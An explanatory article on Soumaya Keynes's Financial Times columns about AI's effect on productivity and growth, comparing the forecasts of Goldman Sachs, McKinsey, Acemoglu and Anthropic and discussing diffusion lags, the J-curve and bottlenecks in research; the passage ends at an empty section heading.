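# Soumaya Keynes's Financial Times columns on AI, productivity and growth

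## Soumaya Keynes, her column and the economics it draws on

Soumaya Keynes is a British economist and journalist who writes a weekly economics column for the Financial Times (FT). She began as an economist at the UK Treasury and then did research at the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a London institute that studies taxes and public spending. She then spent eight years at The Economist, where, according to the Porchlight Books profile *Soumaya Keynes*, she won an award for her commentary on the first Trump administration's trade policy. She joined the FT in July 2023 and has hosted its podcast The Economics Show since May 2024. She still works on trade a good deal, and in 2026 she and the economist Chad Bown published a book, *How to Win a Trade War*.

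On AI, she asks how much the technology will add to economic growth, and how soon. She begins her May 2024 Financial Times column, *How to get big numbers when predicting AI’s effect on growth*, by admitting to "tuning out much of the debate" over whether AI will destroy humanity. If it does turn her into a paper clip, she writes, she will at least have enjoyed spending her last moments as a human on the dispute over growth. (The paper clip comes from a stock example in AI safety, in which a machine told to make as many paper clips as possible uses up everything within reach, including people.) She jokes that the stakes in the growth dispute are "slightly lower", but says there is just as much disagreement.

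Keynes is choosing her subject here. She gives no reason to think the danger is small, so the column isn't evidence either way, though the growth forecasts she compares assume that economic life continues. The early 2026 column also opens by setting fears aside, in lines that the news site OODA Loop reproduces under the title *Where is AI showing up in the productivity data?* The fears this time are milder: that brains will dull as people hand their thinking to digital assistants, and that a language model will take over the columnist's job. The columnist would rather "daydream about a sunnier scenario" in which the new tools bring large productivity gains.

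### Her columns and episodes on AI and the economy

- 10 May 2024, column: *How to get big numbers when predicting AI’s effect on growth*, on why the forecasts differ.
- About August 2024, podcast: *Rethinking the AI boom, with Daron Acemoğlu*, with the MIT economist, on AI, productivity growth and the middle class.
- Early 2026, column: *Where is AI showing up in the productivity data?*, on UK and US figures.
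- 12 March 2026, podcast: *Is AI (finally) making us more productive?*, with the FT journalists John Burn-Murdoch and Sarah O'Connor.
- 8 May 2026, podcast: *Will AI help the Fed conquer inflation?*, with Austan Goolsbee, head of the Chicago Federal Reserve.
- 26 June 2026, podcast: *How to win at AI (if you’re not the US or China)*, with the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan.
- 4 September 2026, podcast: *Memory chip mania isn’t going away*, with Dan Kim of the analysis firm TechInsights, on the chips that AI data centres buy in bulk.
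- 11 September 2026, podcast: *Will US debt burst the AI bubble?*, with the investor Ruchir Sharma. The show's notes name no presenter.

The list is probably incomplete. It includes only two of the well over a hundred columns that a weekly columnist will have written since July 2023. Nothing on it dates from 2023 or from after mid-September 2026.

Keynes clearly wrote the first column, since the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's 2024 notice of it gives her name (misspelt) and the date. The evidence that she wrote the second is indirect. OODA Loop prints neither author nor date, and the notes to the March 2026 episode link to the column without naming its writer, but the link from her own show and the column's joking manner both suggest that it is hers. The episode "AI hype vs reality", of 24 June 2025, went out on the same podcast feed but is part of a series by Martin Wolf and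 Paul Krugman, so it does not belong on the list.

### Two measures of productivity

Labour productivity is the amount of goods and services an economy produces per hour worked (Bloomberg Businessweek, reprinted by Cambridge's Bennett School in *How quickly will artificial intelligence reshape the US job market?*, 2026). Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that neither more labour nor more capital explains.

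A bakery shows the difference. Suppose it bakes 1,000 loaves a day with 100 hours of work, which is 10 loaves an hour. A year later it has 10 per cent more equipment, the same 100 hours and 1,040 loaves. Labour productivity has risen by 4 per cent, to 10.4 loaves an hour. To find out how much of that came from the extra ovens, economists usually multiply the growth in capital by the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. If that share is 30 per cent, the ovens account for 0.3 × 10, or 3 per cent. The remaining 1 per cent is TFP growth: the bakery has found some way to get more out of the same people and the same ovens. In general,

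growth in output per hour = (capital's share × growth in capital per hour) + TFP growth.

Economists call the first term capital deepening. In *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn’t more efficient*, the journalist Tristan Bove (2026) gives the example of a construction worker who trades a shovel for a mechanical excavator. Nobody observes the second term, TFP, directly. Economists calculate it as a remainder, so it includes both better methods and anything the statisticians have mismeasured.

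The distinction matters for AI because, if companies buy enough computing equipment, labour productivity can rise while TFP stands still. Workers then produce more per hour, but only because companies have paid for more equipment. A rise in TFP is better news because it means more output from the same resources.

Both measures grow by amounts that look small in any one year. In *AI alone cannot solve the productivity puzzle*, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2025) puts labour productivity growth in advanced economies at roughly 2 per cent a year in the 1990s and about 0.8 per cent in the past decade. That gap becomes large as it compounds. The table starts output per hour at 100 and adds, for comparison, the 3 per cent a year that the United States achieved around the turn of the century.

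| Growth per year | After 10 years | After 30 years | Years to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 108 | 127 | 87 |
| 2% | 122 | 181 | 35 |
| 3% | 134 | 243 | 23 |

Output per hour doubles in about 35 years if it grows at 2 per cent a year, but takes about 87 years at 0.8 per cent. This is why economists argue over tenths of a percentage point (a rise in growth from 1.5 to 2 per cent is 0.5 percentage points). The forecasts Keynes compares in 2024 range from at most 0.2 percentage points of extra growth a year to around 1.5. After ten years, the low figure would leave output per hour about 2 per cent higher than 0.8 per cent growth alone would, and the high figure about 16 per cent higher.

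### The productivity paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow, who had worked out the subtraction behind TFP thirty years earlier, wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American businesses were spending heavily on information technology, but productivity growth, which had slowed sharply in the 1970s, stayed slow. This combination of a widely used technology and unchanged productivity growth is called the productivity paradox.

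US output per hour did eventually pick up, growing by roughly 3 per cent a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s before the burst faded, as Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (2026) recounts. Bove cites a research brief from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that dates the start of the acceleration in labour productivity to about mid-1996. TFP picked up later, as firms learned to use the equipment they already had, and the full benefit of the internet took several more years to reach the overall data.

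The San Francisco researchers see the same gap between the two measures in American data today. If the parallel holds, they write, an AI boom may already have begun that will "only become clear in retrospect". But the computer boom is a single precedent, and the Social Europe article draws the opposite lesson from it: the boom was brief, it was the only burst of US productivity growth since the 1970s, and AI brings a bottleneck that earlier digital tools largely avoided. The paradox cannot settle the matter by itself, because productivity looks equally flat in a technology's early years whether the gains are delayed or will never come.

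### Why the gains come late

A general-purpose technology is useful in most industries and prompts further inventions in them. Computers and electricity are the usual examples. Electricity changed bakeries, shipyards and kitchens, and people then invented things that made sense only once power was available everywhere.

Breadth makes the eventual gain large, but it also slows diffusion, the spread of a technology from first commercial use to ordinary use across firms. Keynes cites two estimates of how long this takes. The consultancy McKinsey found that technologies take up to 27 years from becoming commercially available to reach a plateau in adoption. Analysts at the bank Goldman Sachs looked at the electric motor and the personal computer, each of which led to a boom in US labour productivity of around 1.5 percentage points a year for a decade. "Awkwardly, these took 20 years to start,"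 Keynes adds. Goldman's estimate measures the time until a technology raises productivity in national statistics, rather than the time until adoption levels off.

Factory electrification is the standard example of what happens in those years, and the economic historian Paul David described it in 1990 with computers in mind. A steam-powered factory had one big engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. The first owners to electrify mostly replaced the engine with one big electric motor and kept the shafts, the belts and the cramped multi-storey building. This saved some fuel, but the large gains came when engineers put a small motor on each machine, because the machines could then be arranged in the order of the work, in a single-storey building with room to move materials. This required new buildings, and managers and workers who knew how to run them.

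Buying the technology is often the smaller part of the expense. A firm that takes up AI may also have to put its records in order, connect old software to new and decide who checks the output. Economists call this complementary investment, since the tool yields little without it. Until the firm changes how work is done, the time an employee saves can be lost. Bove cites a Harvard Business Review study of 200 employees at a US technology company, in which those who used AI finished tasks faster but filled the time with other work and mostly ended up working longer. Training matters as well. In experiments that Harvard researchers ran with the Boston Consulting Group, people with identical AI tools improved their skills, gained new ones or gained none, depending on how they used the tools in their work.

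All this effort can push measured productivity down before it goes up. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this pattern the productivity J-curve, after its shape on a chart. Suppose the bakery, again making 1,000 loaves a day from 100 hours of work, brings in an AI system to plan its baking. For a year, the staff spend 10 of those 100 hours tidying records, testing the system and learning to use it. Output drops to 900 loaves a day, and measured productivity falls from 10 loaves an hour to 9. The following year, the staff spend all 100 hours baking again, the new methods work, and the bakery makes 1,150 loaves a day, or 11.5 an hour.

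Neither figure is quite right. In the first year the bakery produced 900 loaves and a better way of running a bakery, but the statistics count only the loaves. The better method later helps to produce bread, but because nobody recorded it as capital, its contribution is counted as TFP. Measured productivity is therefore too low while firms are building up this unrecorded capital and too high once they are using it.

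The upper part of the J is temporary if a tool only makes existing tasks cheaper. Such a tool raises the level of productivity once, so growth speeds up while the tool spreads and then drops back to its old rate. For growth to stay higher, new inventions have to keep coming, which is the second half of the definition of a general-purpose technology. In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) examine whether generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, can sustain higher growth.

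The J-curve is convenient for optimists because it lets them read a disappointing number as a sign of investment under way. The idea can be tested only when someone attaches a figure and a date to it, as Brynjolfsson has done in a bet with the economist Robert Gordon. The newsletter geekway describes the bet in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*. Brynjolfsson wins if productivity growth in US private non-farm business averages more than 1.8 per cent a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029.

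## The May 2024 column: why forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ

Keynes attributes the disagreement over growth to scale, speed and scope. Scale is how much work AI will affect and how much it will save on that work. She asks whether AI will be "the avocado slicer of food prep, or the microwave". Speed is how soon companies will adopt it, since executives are more cautious than technologists. Scope is whether AI will also bring new products and faster research, which she thinks may be the biggest question. However, the forecasts she compares differ mostly over scale and speed.

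### Three forecasts

In the column, Keynes compares three estimates of what generative AI could add to annual productivity growth. Goldman Sachs said in 2023 that it could add around 1.5 percentage points over a decade in rich countries. McKinsey followed with an estimate of 0.1 to 0.6 points between 2023 and 2040. In 2024 the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu calculated that it would add at most 0.2 points over the next decade. The table shows what each estimate implies for output at the end of the period, if output without AI would be 100.

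| Forecast | Extra growth a year (points) | Years | Output at the end (100 without AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 | 10 | 116 |
| McKinsey, high | 0.6 | 17 | 111 |
| McKinsey, low | 0.1 | 17 | 102 |
| Acemoglu, upper limit | 0.2 | 10 | 102 |

Keynes reports the numbers accurately, but they are less comparable than they look when listed together. The Goldman figure comes from a March 2023 note by Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues, who put the gain in US labour productivity at just under 1.5 percentage points a year and the average for all the countries they cover at 1.4. Their US estimates range from roughly 0.3 to 3 points, depending heavily on how difficult a task AI can manage. At the low end, they assume it can "skim a short article to gather the main point", and at the high end, that it can analyse the cost of medical care in every US hospital.

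The range in McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI* is for the world economy. It holds only if people whose work AI takes over move to other work that is at least as productive as what they did in 2022. For the United States alone, CFO Dive gives McKinsey's figure as 0.7 points a year through 2040, about half of Goldman's.

### How Acemoglu gets a small number

Acemoglu's paper, *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applies a version of a result called Hulten's theorem. To find the gain for the whole economy, multiply the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. Economists call this a task-based estimate. Keynes gives rounded inputs of about 5 per cent of tasks and savings of about 15 per cent, so

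0.05 × 0.15 = 0.0075, or 0.75 per cent.

That is the gain over ten years. Per year it is less than 0.1 points.

Acemoglu explained where the inputs come from in an interview in *Gen AI* (Nathan and Grimberg 2024), which Goldman Sachs published about six weeks after the column. He began with a study by Eloundou and colleagues, who found that AI could transform about 20 per cent of tasks. Economists call these tasks exposed to AI. But paying a person may still be cheaper than using AI, so he turned to Thompson and colleagues, who estimated that companies could profitably automate only 23 per cent of exposed tasks within ten years. That leaves 4.6 per cent of all tasks (0.199 × 0.23).

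He estimated the savings by averaging the results of two experiments, one on professional writing and one on customer service, and got 27 per cent of labour costs. But labour is only part of what a task costs. He skips this step in the interview, but his totals imply a labour share of about 53 per cent, which reduces the overall saving to roughly 14 per cent. Multiplying 4.6 per cent by 14 per cent gives his ceiling, a rise in TFP of 0.66 per cent over the decade. The early abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) gives 0.71 per cent, which is consistent with the 15 per cent saving that Keynes cites.

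Acemoglu then lowers the figure to 0.53 per cent because the experiments covered work that AI learns easily. He expects smaller savings in work that depends on a lot of context or has no objective measure of success that a system could learn from.

His GDP figure is higher than his TFP figure because of investment. When TFP rises, equipment earns more, so firms buy more of it. Take the formula from the bakery example, with a capital share of 40 per cent, and suppose that firms invest until capital has grown as fast as output. TFP then has to supply the other 60 per cent of the growth:

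growth in output per hour = TFP growth ÷ 0.6.

A TFP gain of 0.53 per cent corresponds to a GDP gain of 0.9 per cent, the figure Acemoglu gave in the interview, and a TFP gain of 0.66 per cent corresponds to a GDP gain of 1.1 per cent. According to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, his range for GDP is 1.1 to 1.6 per cent over ten years. Capital would have to grow faster than output for GDP to reach the top of that range, which is plausible if firms are buying software and machines to replace labour.

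The 1.6 per cent over ten years is 0.16 points a year, so Keynes's "at most 0.2" looks like the top of the GDP range, rounded up. GDP is the right figure to compare with the other two forecasts because, if hours worked stay the same, it grows at the same rate as labour productivity, which is what Goldman and McKinsey estimated.

### Is 5 per cent of tasks too low?

The 23 per cent is the shakiest input, because Thompson and colleagues studied only computer vision, software that interprets images, and Acemoglu applies their result to AI in general. In the same report, Joseph Briggs, one of the economists behind the 2023 Goldman note, objects that the cost of new technologies tends to fall fast, and that an AI application costs very little to run once it has been built. He assumes that AI will eventually automate 25 per cent of all work tasks.

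Briggs also calculated how much each assumption matters. Goldman estimates a TFP gain of 9.2 per cent, while Acemoglu estimates 0.53 per cent. About half of that gap comes from whether to count only the tasks that are profitable to automate within ten years. The two sides barely differ on how many tasks AI could do in principle. Over a quarter of the gap comes from new tasks and from displaced workers finding new jobs. Acemoglu leaves these out, and they belong mostly to the question of scope.

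Acemoglu agrees that AI will improve and get cheaper, but he doubts that more data and chips will make this happen quickly. Twice as much text from Reddit might make a model better at small talk, he says, without helping a customer-service agent fix somebody's video service. He adds that small firms may be slow to adopt AI, and that much work in transport, manufacturing and mining involves dealing with the physical world. These are reasons to expect slow progress in what AI can do, but they don't really address Briggs's point about price. A model can get cheaper to run without becoming more capable, and each fall in price makes more of the exposed tasks worth automating.

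The savings rate has drawn criticism too. Acemoglu left out a third experiment, in which programmers using the coding assistant GitHub Copilot saved 56 per cent. Briggs notes that including it would have raised the average from 27 per cent to 36. Acemoglu replies that the programmers were writing simple routines of a kind Copilot had trained on extensively, and that he doesn't expect such savings on open-ended work.

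This matters much less. Using 36 per cent raises his ceiling only from 0.66 to about 0.9 per cent. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic, includes a far higher estimate, drawn from conversations with the company's model Claude, which implies that AI cuts the time a task takes by about 80 per cent. The paper's own starting assumptions, based on field trials, are much lower. Even the 80 per cent figure would lift Acemoglu's result only to about 2 per cent. Keeping his 27 per cent but assuming firms automate every exposed task would give 2.8 per cent. So his estimate is low mainly because he expects firms to hand over few tasks within ten years, which is a judgement about speed as much as scale.

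### Which decade?

Keynes's most useful observation is that the 1.5 points in the Goldman forecast apply to "a decade", but "not the one starting now". In the original note, Hatzius and colleagues describe a ten-year period that begins when roughly half of businesses have adopted generative AI, which is about the level of adoption at which the 20-year waits for productivity gains from the electric motor and the personal computer ended. They call the timing hard to predict, and in March 2023 they left the boom out of their baseline economic forecasts. They calculate that the annual boost would be about half as large if the gains took 20 years to arrive, and a third as large if the gains took 30.

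Goldman's forecast of 1.5 and Acemoglu's of 0.2 therefore cover different decades. When Goldman put dates on its forecast in October 2023, it expected AI to add only 0.1 points to US growth in 2027 and 0.4 points in 2034, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Goldman Lifts US, Global Long-Term Growth Forecasts on AI Boost* (2023). Acemoglu said in the June 2024 interview that the forecasts seemed to differ more on timing than on "the ultimate promise of the technology".

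Timing explains only part of the difference. The 0.4 points are a net figure. Briggs says that AI will draw some investment away from other technologies, and that productivity would have grown more slowly without AI. After allowing for both, he estimates that AI will raise US GDP by 6.1 per cent by 2034, nearly seven times Acemoglu's 0.9 per cent for about the same years.

Besides McKinsey's 27 years to a plateau in adoption, Keynes points to low current use as a reason to expect a wait. She cites a later Goldman note on surveys in which fewer than one company in 20 reported using generative AI in regular production. In the note, the Goldman analysts still expect most of the boost to global GDP to come after 2030. Briggs says in Goldman Sachs' *AI is showing very positive signs of boosting GDP* that he doesn't expect a big effect on productivity until many more firms use AI in their ordinary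 work. By late 2025, 18 per cent of American firms used AI, according to US Census Bureau figures that Korinek and colleagues cite.

The McKinsey report also shows how far adoption can lag behind what the technology can do. Its analysts estimate that existing technology could in principle automate activities that take up 60 to 70 per cent of employees' time. But somebody has to build a product for each activity, the product has to cost less than the worker, and then employers have to adopt it. The analysts therefore expect automation to reach half of today's work activities between 2030 and 2060, with 2045 as the midpoint.

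A 20-year lag may be too long to assume. The figure rests on two technologies, and for one of them, the computer, the lag was about 15 years. The personal computer went on sale in 1981, and the productivity boom began in the mid-1990s. The Goldman economist Elsie Peng also uses 15 years in a July 2026 research note, described in *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Peng compared industries and found that computing slightly reduced productivity growth for four years. A statistically significant gain appeared only after eight years, and the effect peaked at about 0.6 points in year 12. If AI follows the same pattern from ChatGPT's release in 2022, the first clear gains would come around 2030 and the peak around 2034. A 20-year lag would put the start of the boom in 2042.

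Part of the delay with computers came from costly components and from uses, such as the internet, that were worth little until many people had joined. The biggest cause was reorganisation. Each dollar spent on hardware required at least another $1.70 for software, data systems and new ways of working, and this spending took off only in the mid-1990s. With AI, hardware spending is rising faster than it did at the same stage of the computer boom, but reorganisation seems to be going more slowly.

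The 2023 Goldman note gives a reason to expect a shorter wait this time. People can use a chatbot without training, and ChatGPT had a million users within five days of its launch. But redesigning a claims department takes much longer than signing up for a chatbot. Even on Peng's shorter timetable, most of the ten years after Keynes's column would pass before the effect peaked.

### Forecasts since the column

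The gap between forecasts has not narrowed. The published version of *The simple macroeconomics of AI* keeps the ceiling of 0.66 per cent. Oxford Economics' *The economic impact of AI* has a central case in which AI raises US productivity by around 3.5 per cent over a decade, or about a third of a percentage point a year. Lichtenberg reports that Goldman's official view in July 2026 was still that AI would "meaningfully boost productivity growth over the next decade".

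AI companies' estimates are higher. In 2025 Anthropic's economists estimated that existing models could add 1.8 percentage points to annual US labour productivity growth and 1.1 points to annual TFP growth, according to TIME. The estimate assumes that AI spreads fully through the economy within ten years. Like Goldman's 1.5, the 1.8 therefore depends on an adoption schedule that nobody can yet confirm.

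In September 2026, Korinek and colleagues published three scenarios in which the US economy grows by 2.4, 5.4 or 15.4 per cent in the year to January 2030. These totals include the 2 per cent by which the economy would grow without AI in their model, so the figures to compare with Keynes's are the 0.4, 3.4 or 13.4 percentage points that AI adds.

| Scenario | Share of tasks done with AI | Productivity gain on those tasks | GDP above the no-AI path | GDP growth |
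|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 35% | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| Substantial | 12% | 57% | 8.3% | 5.4% |
| Extreme | 30% | over 100% | 32.4% | 15.4% |

The modest scenario is very close to Acemoglu's estimate. In his estimate, AI affects 4.6 per cent of tasks and saves 27 per cent of their labour cost. In the scenario, AI raises productivity by 35 per cent in 4 per cent of tasks, which means those tasks take 26 per cent less time. The main difference is that the scenario reaches this point by 2030, several years sooner than his estimate does.

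His multiplication also works fairly well for the other scenarios. Multiplying the share of tasks by the time saved and by labour's 60 per cent share of income gives TFP gains of roughly 0.6, 2.6 and 10 per cent, compared with 0.7, 3.1 and 13.4 per cent in the full model. So most of the gap between a forecast like Acemoglu's and the extreme scenario comes from different assumptions about scale and speed, as Keynes said of the 2024 forecasts. Investment widens the gap further, because the capital stock in the extreme scenario ends up 56 per cent larger than it would have been without AI.

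The larger scenarios require rapid change. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 people used AI in about 10 per cent of the cases where it could help. By 2030 that share reaches 20 per cent in the modest scenario, 40 per cent in the substantial one and 60 per cent in the extreme one. Growth in 1999, the fastest year of the dot-com boom, was 4.7 per cent, below the rate in the substantial scenario.

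Korinek and colleagues liken their substantial scenario to the 2023 forecasts from Goldman and McKinsey, but in doing so they overlook the distinction that Keynes drew. Goldman's extra 1.5 percentage points a year begin only after widespread adoption, whereas the scenario has GDP 8.3 per cent higher by the start of 2030. McKinsey's 0.6 points a year for generative AI would add only about 4 per cent between 2023 and 2030. Reaching 8.3 per cent requires McKinsey's much wider range for all automation technologies together, 0.5 to 3.4 points a year.

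The scenarios come from Anthropic, which sells AI. They are not predictions, and Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to them. *What will our economic future look like?* lists criticisms from outside economists who read a draft. Some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show. RAND, a research institute, has also modelled an extreme case. In its model, fully autonomous AI adds an average of 3.8 percentage points a year to growth compared with AI that only assists people. RAND's analysts present this as an upper bound that assumes the technology is safe and works.

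Anton Korinek, who leads this work at Anthropic, gives adoption as much weight as Keynes does. AI will have no economic impact if it "can do amazing things but nobody uses it," he says in Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026). Almost all of the divergence between the three scenarios comes after 2027. He expects the next year or two to show how fast AI is improving and spreading, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), although other economic shocks could obscure the early signs.

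## Whether AI will speed up innovation: Cowen, Acemoglu and Ben Jones

Keynes calls scope (new products and faster research) "perhaps the bigger question". She contrasts two economists who expect a lot from it, Tyler Cowen of George Mason University and Ben Jones of Northwestern University, with Acemoglu, who expects little.

### What Acemoglu's estimate leaves out

Cowen made his criticism on his blog, Marginal Revolution, in April 2024. He objects more to Acemoglu's method than to his estimate. Multiplying a share of tasks by a cost saving counts only cheaper ways of doing existing work, and Acemoglu's core model has a single good, so no new products can appear. Economists sometimes treat a product that doesn't exist yet as having an infinite price. When it goes on sale, the price falls to something people can afford, and the benefit can be far larger than that of cutting a few per cent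 off the cost of an old product. How much larger depends on how good the existing substitutes were. Cowen's example is Character.ai, a service that lets people chat with artificial characters. Keynes paraphrases this as "chatbots impersonating Shakespeare or Elon Musk".

Productivity figures would leave out much of that benefit. If someone would pay £20 a month for a chatbot and gets it for £5, GDP includes the £5 but not the other £15. Cowen himself says this kind of surplus, which TFP does not capture, is what matters for consumers. The column compares measured growth, but his point about new goods is stronger as a claim about how much better off people will be.

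Cowen also objects that AI may drive the least productive firms out of business, as foreign trade does, and so raise average productivity. Acemoglu also excludes better science because the results may take more than ten years to arrive. If large gains come in years 10 to 15, Cowen writes, the paper is misleading even if its wording is defensible. A second critic, in *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, points to improvements in work that machines already do, such as better search results from the same amount of computing.

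Acemoglu gives three reasons for leaving out new tasks, in a passage that Cowen quotes. First, the effects of new tasks are hard to measure. Second, the technology industry is focusing on automation and on making money online, for instance from advertisements on search pages and social media. Third, the more beneficial uses may require new institutions and regulation. Keynes reports only the second reason. It is also the easiest to challenge, because customers can use a general-purpose model for purposes its developer didn't intend. Cowen calls it wrong but offers no evidence about where the industry's effort goes. Acemoglu also warns that some new tasks will do harm, such as designing algorithms to manipulate people online. Cowen replies that the paper gives no evidence that most new AI products would be harmful.

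Acemoglu's own account of economic history makes his omission of new tasks look large. In Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026), an interview with Cowen recorded in July, he credits new tasks with much of America's post-war wage growth. Citing research by the economist David Autor, he says they account for 40 to 50 per cent of the work Americans do today. They took decades to reach that share, so it doesn't show that AI will create many new tasks by 2034. But he also tells Cowen that AI will raise productivity both "through doing new things" and through savings on existing work, and his published figure covers only the savings.

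### Acemoglu's position since 2024

Keynes interviewed Acemoglu for her Financial Times podcast in an episode released on 2 September 2024. According to MIT News, he said that, with the right policies, AI could help workers communicate better and control their own data. He wanted a public debate about a "socially beneficial different direction of technology", which he thought would transform the industry. He thinks AI could do valuable new things but doubts that companies will develop them under present incentives. He was still making that argument in February 2026, in MIT Learn's *AI is not improving productivity*.

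In June 2026 Acemoglu told Fortune that for huge productivity gains from automation "we really, really need something close to AGI" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can match people at nearly all mental work. His remark follows from his arithmetic, in which very large gains require AI to take over a large share of tasks and do them much more cheaply. Gains can also come from new tasks rather than automation, and his example is the podcast, which greatly expanded the demand for news.

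When Cowen asked Acemoglu in July whether he would revise his estimates, Acemoglu said he would raise them "a little bit, but not radically". The models had advanced faster than he expected, but the applications built on them had developed slowly. He thought AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, might change this within two or three years by making it easier to build ready-made products for small firms. Cowen suggested AI should add at least half a percentage point to productivity growth, as computers did in the late 1990s. "I wish it were," Acemoglu replied. He expects one or two very good years between 2024 and 2034, in an otherwise unremarkable decade.

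Cowen and Acemoglu are closer than their argument in 2024 suggested. Both reject the "crazy utopian" forecasts, but Cowen's estimate is still higher. His extra half a point of growth a year would raise output by about 5 per cent over ten years, roughly three times the top of Acemoglu's published range for GDP.

### Why research could matter more than automation

A ten-year forecast is especially likely to miss the effects of better research. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Generative AI at the Crossroads* by comparing the light bulb with the microscope. The light bulb raised productivity once, by making workplaces safer and better lit, while the microscope contributed to one discovery after another because it made research more productive. They place the electric dynamo, a general-purpose technology, between the two.

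Suppose one tool raises productivity by 5 per cent over ten years and then adds nothing more, while another permanently raises annual growth by 0.2 percentage points. After ten years the second tool has raised productivity by only 2 per cent. It catches up after about 25 years, and after 50 it has added more than 10 per cent.

Baily and colleagues think generative AI has features of both the dynamo and the microscope. However, they warn that it may only replace the fading contribution of earlier digital technology, leaving growth at its current rate.

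### Falling research productivity

Keynes's reason for thinking that AI could do a lot for research is that research has become so much less productive. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, use the formula

growth = research productivity × research effort.

Their best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity must have fallen to about an eighteenth of its former level.

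The column's factor of 41 comes from the same calculation for the whole US economy since the 1930s. Research effort rose about 23-fold over that time. Dividing 23 by 41 gives 0.56, so productivity growth fell to a little over half its earlier rate. Warsh, in *The great productivity stagnation*, quotes the economists' summary that research productivity halves every 13 years. If AI doubled research productivity, it would return to its level of 13 years earlier.

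However, the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that the number of researchers has already risen enormously, and growth has not sped up. If AI adds research effort equivalent to a few million more researchers, the decline in research productivity may offset much of the gain. And if ideas get harder to find because people have already found the easy ones, faster research would use up the remaining easy ideas sooner, and the boost to growth would shrink over time. This makes the microscope's lasting effect less certain than the comparison with the light bulb implies.

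### Ben Jones's case, and his bottlenecks

Keynes writes that Ben Jones thinks faster research could raise productivity by more than even the most optimistic automation forecast. He explains why in a San Francisco Fed talk, *Benjamin F. Jones* (2026). US income per person is 18 to 20 times what it was in 1870, mainly because people found new ways of doing things. A technology that speeds up discovery therefore speeds up the main source of growth, and Jones says AI will arguably matter most in this way.

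He also has a reason to expect AI to be good at it. Many discoveries combine existing ideas, but one person can master only a shrinking share of what is known, so researchers specialize more narrowly and do worse when they leave their field. A model trained on text from every field doesn't have that limit. Google DeepMind's GNoME, for example, learned from known stable materials and proposed about ten times as many new ones.

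The column presents Jones as an optimist, but his later work is much more cautious. A list of promising materials is only the start of a research project, since somebody still has to make them, test them and find a use for them. Jones thinks research works much like a rocket, which can't fly without an engine even if it has a thousand other excellent parts.

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, quantifies this with a harmonic average, which gives most weight to whatever goes worst. The harmonic average of 1 and infinity is 2, whereas the ordinary average is infinity. He assumes that a third of research spending goes on machines, buildings and materials, and the rest on people. If everything in that third became infinitely productive, research would be only 2.25 times as fast. Part of the gain, a factor of 1.5, comes from no longer being held up by the machines'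 share of the work. The laboratory can then put the money it saves towards people, which gives another factor of 1.5. If AI can do only half of the non-human work, because the rest needs equipment such as microscopes and particle accelerators, even infinite intelligence makes research just 1.44 times as fast.

These figures allow a rough check on the column's claim. US income per person grows at about 2 per cent a year. If all of that growth came from research, and firms used new ideas at once, a factor of 1.44 would add 0.9 percentage points, less than the 1.5 points in the Goldman forecast. A factor of 2.25 would add 2.5 points, which is more than the forecast. So whether Jones's model supports the claim depends on how much of the research process AI can do.

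The limits rise steeply once AI takes over work from human researchers as well. The table applies Jones's formula to infinitely productive machines.

| Share of researchers' tasks that machines take over | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

However capable machines are, they must take over slightly more than half of researchers' tasks to speed up innovation tenfold. Beyond that point, extending AI to more tasks helps far more than improving it at the tasks it already does.

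The weak part of the argument is the choice of average. Jones bases it on a study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covers hundreds of scientific and technical fields and finds that the harmonic average fits the typical one. But they compared teams of people, and AI may not combine with people in the way that people combine with each other. Jones also points out that a computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. Charles Jones, a different economist who co-wrote the 2020 study, makes a similar point about the wider economy in *AI and Our Economic Future*. A desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. He still thinks it quite possible that AI will speed up growth, with weak links slowing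 the process.

The bottleneck is tighter in some fields than in others. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, observes that new drugs and chips need physical tests, while AI can write, run and correct software thousands of times on a computer. Jones expects the largest effects in software and pure mathematics, and much smaller ones in drug development and particle physics.

AI's research results in 2026 fit that expectation, at least in mathematics, where AI has solved famous open problems. Economists have not yet traced any gain in national output to such discoveries. A proof adds to GDP only when somebody uses it in something they sell, and a promising drug still needs years of trials. The evidence in Baily and colleagues' 2026 article comes from earlier stages of the process. About 60 listed companies a quarter mention AI in connection with research, and American AI patents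 have been about 50 per cent above their earlier level. But the patents rose in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT, and a company can mention AI without discovering anything. An early effect on output is most likely in software, because a firm can sell new code as soon as it works.

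## The 2026 column: looking for AI in the productivity figures

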